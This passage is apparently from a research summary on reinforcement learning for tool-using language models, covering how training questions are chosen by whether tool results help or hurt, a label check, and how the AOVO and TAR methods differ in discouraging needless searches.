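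At the start of reinforcement learning, half of the questions come from the repairable group and a quarter from a group in which tool results do harm. Calling a tool substantially helps or hurts on these questions, so a reward for the final answer also teaches the model when to call one. As the model improves, software re-estimates these effects and adjusts the mix of questions, which adds less than 4% to the computing needed to generate runs. To check the labels, Cui and colleagues compared two sets of continuations, neither of which had a tool result. Chance differences put only 2.3% of cases in the repairable or harmful groups, compared with 53% when they used real results.

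They report leading accuracy on 12 test sets. If the improvement comes from the choice of questions, the problem with earlier training may be partly its data. The experiment that Wang, Peng and colleagues propose would then need to vary the questions as well as the reward.

During the imitation stage, AOVO teaches the model to answer easy questions without tools, but it drops those questions from reinforcement learning. If the model later starts to search for facts it already knows, AOVO's reward does not discourage it, whereas TAR penalises those searches.
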